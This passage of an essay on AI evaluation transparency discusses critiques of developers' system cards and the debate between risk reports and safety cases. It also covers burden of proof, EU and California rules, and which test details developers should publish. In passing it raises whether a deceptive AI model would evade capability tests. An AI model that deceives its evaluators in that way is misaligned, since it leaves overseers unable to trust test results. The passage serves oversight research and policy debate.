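Other participants were not satisfied. One was not reassured to hear that Anthropic would have a better procedure by the time AI models became really dangerous. If developers can't design good tests for fairly passive models, they will probably find it harder for models that act on their own initiative. Another pointed out that Anthropic expected AI to improve very quickly, so it might have only months to get from tests that could miss serious problems to tests that almost certainly wouldn't. This participant thought Anthropic should explain how it would do that.

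I think the "just reporting evals" reply answers only part of the original criticism. Nobody can fault Anthropic for failing to prove something it didn't claim. But the question about deceptive AI models concerns what the results are evidence for, so it arises with or without a safety case. In the discussion, the Anthropic researchers said that they had mostly searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave, instead of repeating a fixed list of tests, and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in the earlier versions they examined. These are reasons to think the likelihood ratio is above 1, and readers of a system card need them too.

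### Results without reasons

Zach Stein-Perlman makes a broader complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He thinks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their test results supported the claim that their AI models were safe enough. Unlike the forum critic, he is writing about tests of dangerous capabilities, which the companies did use to make that claim.

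One of his examples is OpenAI's 2025 model o3. OpenAI reported four tests of its biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but didn't explain how it could tell that o3 couldn't already do this, or what result would have shown that it could.

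The other two companies had similar gaps. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing its scores with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant. It also repeatedly said that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

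Stein-Perlman's criticism partly supports the case-dependent reading, because he shows how little a score implies about safety when nobody has argued that the two are connected. But he can partly interpret the o3 results without OpenAI's help. Scores at or above expert level seem to him to suggest dangerous ability, and certainly don't rule it out. To draw that conclusion, readers needed the comparison with experts, which is a fact about the test.

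Stein-Perlman asks only that developers publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 does the first two for CB-2, but readers of the Mythos 5.2 card were still asking for the third more than a year later. Stein-Perlman also didn't expect test results to affect training and release decisions much in practice. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is an important exception, though OpenAI based that decision on how the model tended to behave, whereas Stein-Perlman was discussing what models are able to do.

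### Risk reports or safety cases?

If developers don't explain their results well, one remedy would be to require a full safety case. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues against making this the main form of transparency. He would prefer a risk report that compiles all significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company, including dangerous incidents, interviews with employees, and whether the company had kept its commitments. Its writers would only have to interpret the evidence enough to decide what was important.

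Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases for the risks that worry him most. He also thinks that people who set out to argue that an AI model is safe will reason badly about it. The company would probably go ahead even if they couldn't show that the model was safe, and it would want the safety case to make it look good, so employees would have less reason to look for signs of danger. In a risk report, their explicit task would at least be to present the strongest evidence on both sides. Because people disagree so much about the risks from powerful AI, he thinks they will find the evidence more useful than one company's argument.

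He admits that companies could also pressure the people who write risk reports. The staff survey that METR criticized is an example, because Anthropic was collecting evidence for a risk report. Anthropic also used its report on Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for a conclusion, so the report's writers had the same incentive as people writing a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a bad safety case. Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case just to confirm a decision it has already made. A proper safety case depends on finding and reducing hazards, which starts before there is anything to test. For example, a developer might change the training data so that an AI model learns less about weapons, or managers might reject a planned design because it would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. These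 decisions would be part of the evidence for safety.

Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases that rely only on tests of a finished system. That criticism also applies to most system cards, which mainly report tests. Feakins and colleagues also complain that some AI researchers have taken the safety-case approach to mean that developers can stop testing once they have one compelling argument.

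Feakins and colleagues describe how a developer ought to write a safety case, and Greenblatt predicts how AI companies will write them under commercial pressure, so both could be right. Greenblatt also suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticize. That combination seems better than either document alone for anyone who wants to use the results, because they would still have the evidence if the argument failed.

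Companies also don't have to wait for a release to publish a risk report, which matters because they may use their most capable AI models internally for months first. Greenblatt suggests that full risk reports could become necessary once AI speeds up progress in algorithms by a factor of about 1.5. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That is a different measure, but it is some evidence that full reports may already be necessary.

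### Who has to prove what?

Greenblatt himself raises the obvious objection to publishing evidence without a safety case, which is that it moves the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that makes them look bad. If they have to argue for safety, the likely conclusion is that they can't, which sounds like a reason to pause. Publishing only the evidence would probably lead people to conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, and that sounds like permission to continue.

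Some critics of evaluation organisations say that outside testers let companies carry on until somebody proves that a particular AI system is dangerous. They think companies should instead have to prove that their research won't cause a catastrophe. They point out that AISI says its tests aren't comprehensive and don't show that a system is safe. Defenders of the organisations answer that lawmakers will find it easier to require tests that already exist. They compare AI with medicines, where the US government tightened its rules over decades and didn't require manufacturers to prove that a drug works until after a public outcry in the early 1960s.

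Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he doubts that "the company can't demonstrate safety" will be enough to make anyone act, and he expects insisting on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He thinks developers who can no longer make a convincing argument for safety should say so openly, and that outsiders should object loudly if they don't.

The burden of proof matters most when a result is inconclusive. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi cites an estimate that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data, the estimate was 2 or more.

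Nobody could use these numbers to prove that progress had doubled, or that it hadn't. The estimate includes speed-ups from any cause, so AI's own contribution could be smaller. Anthropic said in the system card that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. thezvi thought Anthropic had to act as if it had, because the evidence couldn't rule that out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July AI models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

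The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. The announcement came in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. According to the explanation thezvi quotes, the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* enough acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future AI models. The announcement was therefore based on a forecast rather than a new measurement of Mythos 5.2.

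Publishing results shifts the burden of proof only if people accept the results in place of an argument that the system is safe. A regulator could require developers to publish every test and still forbid a release unless the developer had shown that the risk was acceptable.

### What the rules require

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. Along with evaluation results, they have to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and say when that justification would no longer hold. They also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently.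 The public may get only a summary of the report.

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, large developers releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but they don't have to show that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy falls somewhere in between. Under version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic publishes risk reports that evaluate how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures in place to reduce the risk, which requires judgement as well as results. After METR's investigation in November, Sam McCandlish promised a further report, including an account of how Anthropic measures up to the policy, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. OpenAI now lists safety cases among its processes, but a company can use a safety case for its own decisions without letting outsiders read it.

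These requirements are mostly about whether the developer has assessed or justified a risk. Apart from the EU's random samples, they do little to help someone use the results in a different argument.

### Publishing results that other people can use

Suppose the developer in the network example decides not to write a safety case but wants its 60 attempts to be useful to others. The table lists what the developer would need to publish.

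| What to publish | In the network test | What other people could work out |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested | Whether it was the released assistant, an earlier version or one without safety training | Whether the result applies to the AI model that people can use |
| The conditions | The prompts, tools, computing budget, defences and scoring rule | Whether an attacker with better tools might do better |
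| The elicitation | Any fine-tuning, and how the same methods worked on AI models known to be good at intrusion | How likely a dangerous AI model would be to fail |
| The outcome of each attempt | How far the AI model got, and what stopped it | Whether it was close to succeeding |
| Known faults | Attempts in which the server or scoring program broke | How many of the 60 failures should count |

Even a small difference between versions can matter. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results would be poor evidence about customers' use of Mythos 5.2, but they might be exactly what is needed to study the risks inside Anthropic.

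Elicitation can affect scores more than a new generation of AI model does. Stein-Perlman compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Readers who didn't know why couldn't tell whether the newer version was still far from some level of danger or had been past it for months.

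The number of attempts can matter even more. DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. Stein-Perlman says the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Readers could not have worked out the second score from the first alone.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that an AI model gets one attempt at each of 20 tasks and succeeds at three, which is 15%. It might have a 15% chance on every task. With ten independent attempts at each one, it would then solve about

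1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ ≈ 80%

of the tasks. Or it might always solve those three tasks and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts would still give 15%. The average is the same in both cases, so a reader would need the results of repeated attempts at each task to tell them apart.

Known faults in a test can easily go unmentioned in the next report. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so well on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, that the company no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for Claude 4 and said only that its models were below the threshold. A reader of only the later report might have relied on a test that Anthropic no longer trusted.

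If testers report the faults, readers can often correct for them. Suppose the server had crashed during 12 of the 60 attempts in the network test. Those 12 failures would not be evidence of the AI model's ability or inability, and with the remaining 48 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 6% instead of 4.9%. A reader could calculate this without asking the developer, but only if the developer had mentioned the crashes.

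Developers have good reasons to keep some evaluation details private. Publishing the test questions can let future AI models memorize them, and a detailed record of a successful attack could help criminals. Commercial secrets are a harder case. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, but they can't examine it. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help if more people could see it.

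Greenblatt suggests that companies publish a redaction policy and let outside experts see what they removed. The experts would say publicly whether the company had followed its policy and whether the redactions hid important evidence of risk. For the network test, the developer could keep the intrusion tools and full transcripts private but publish how far the AI model got in each attempt. It could also give an outside laboratory the replica and access to the model. Anyone who doubted the 60 failures could then ask the laboratory to repeat the test with different prompts.
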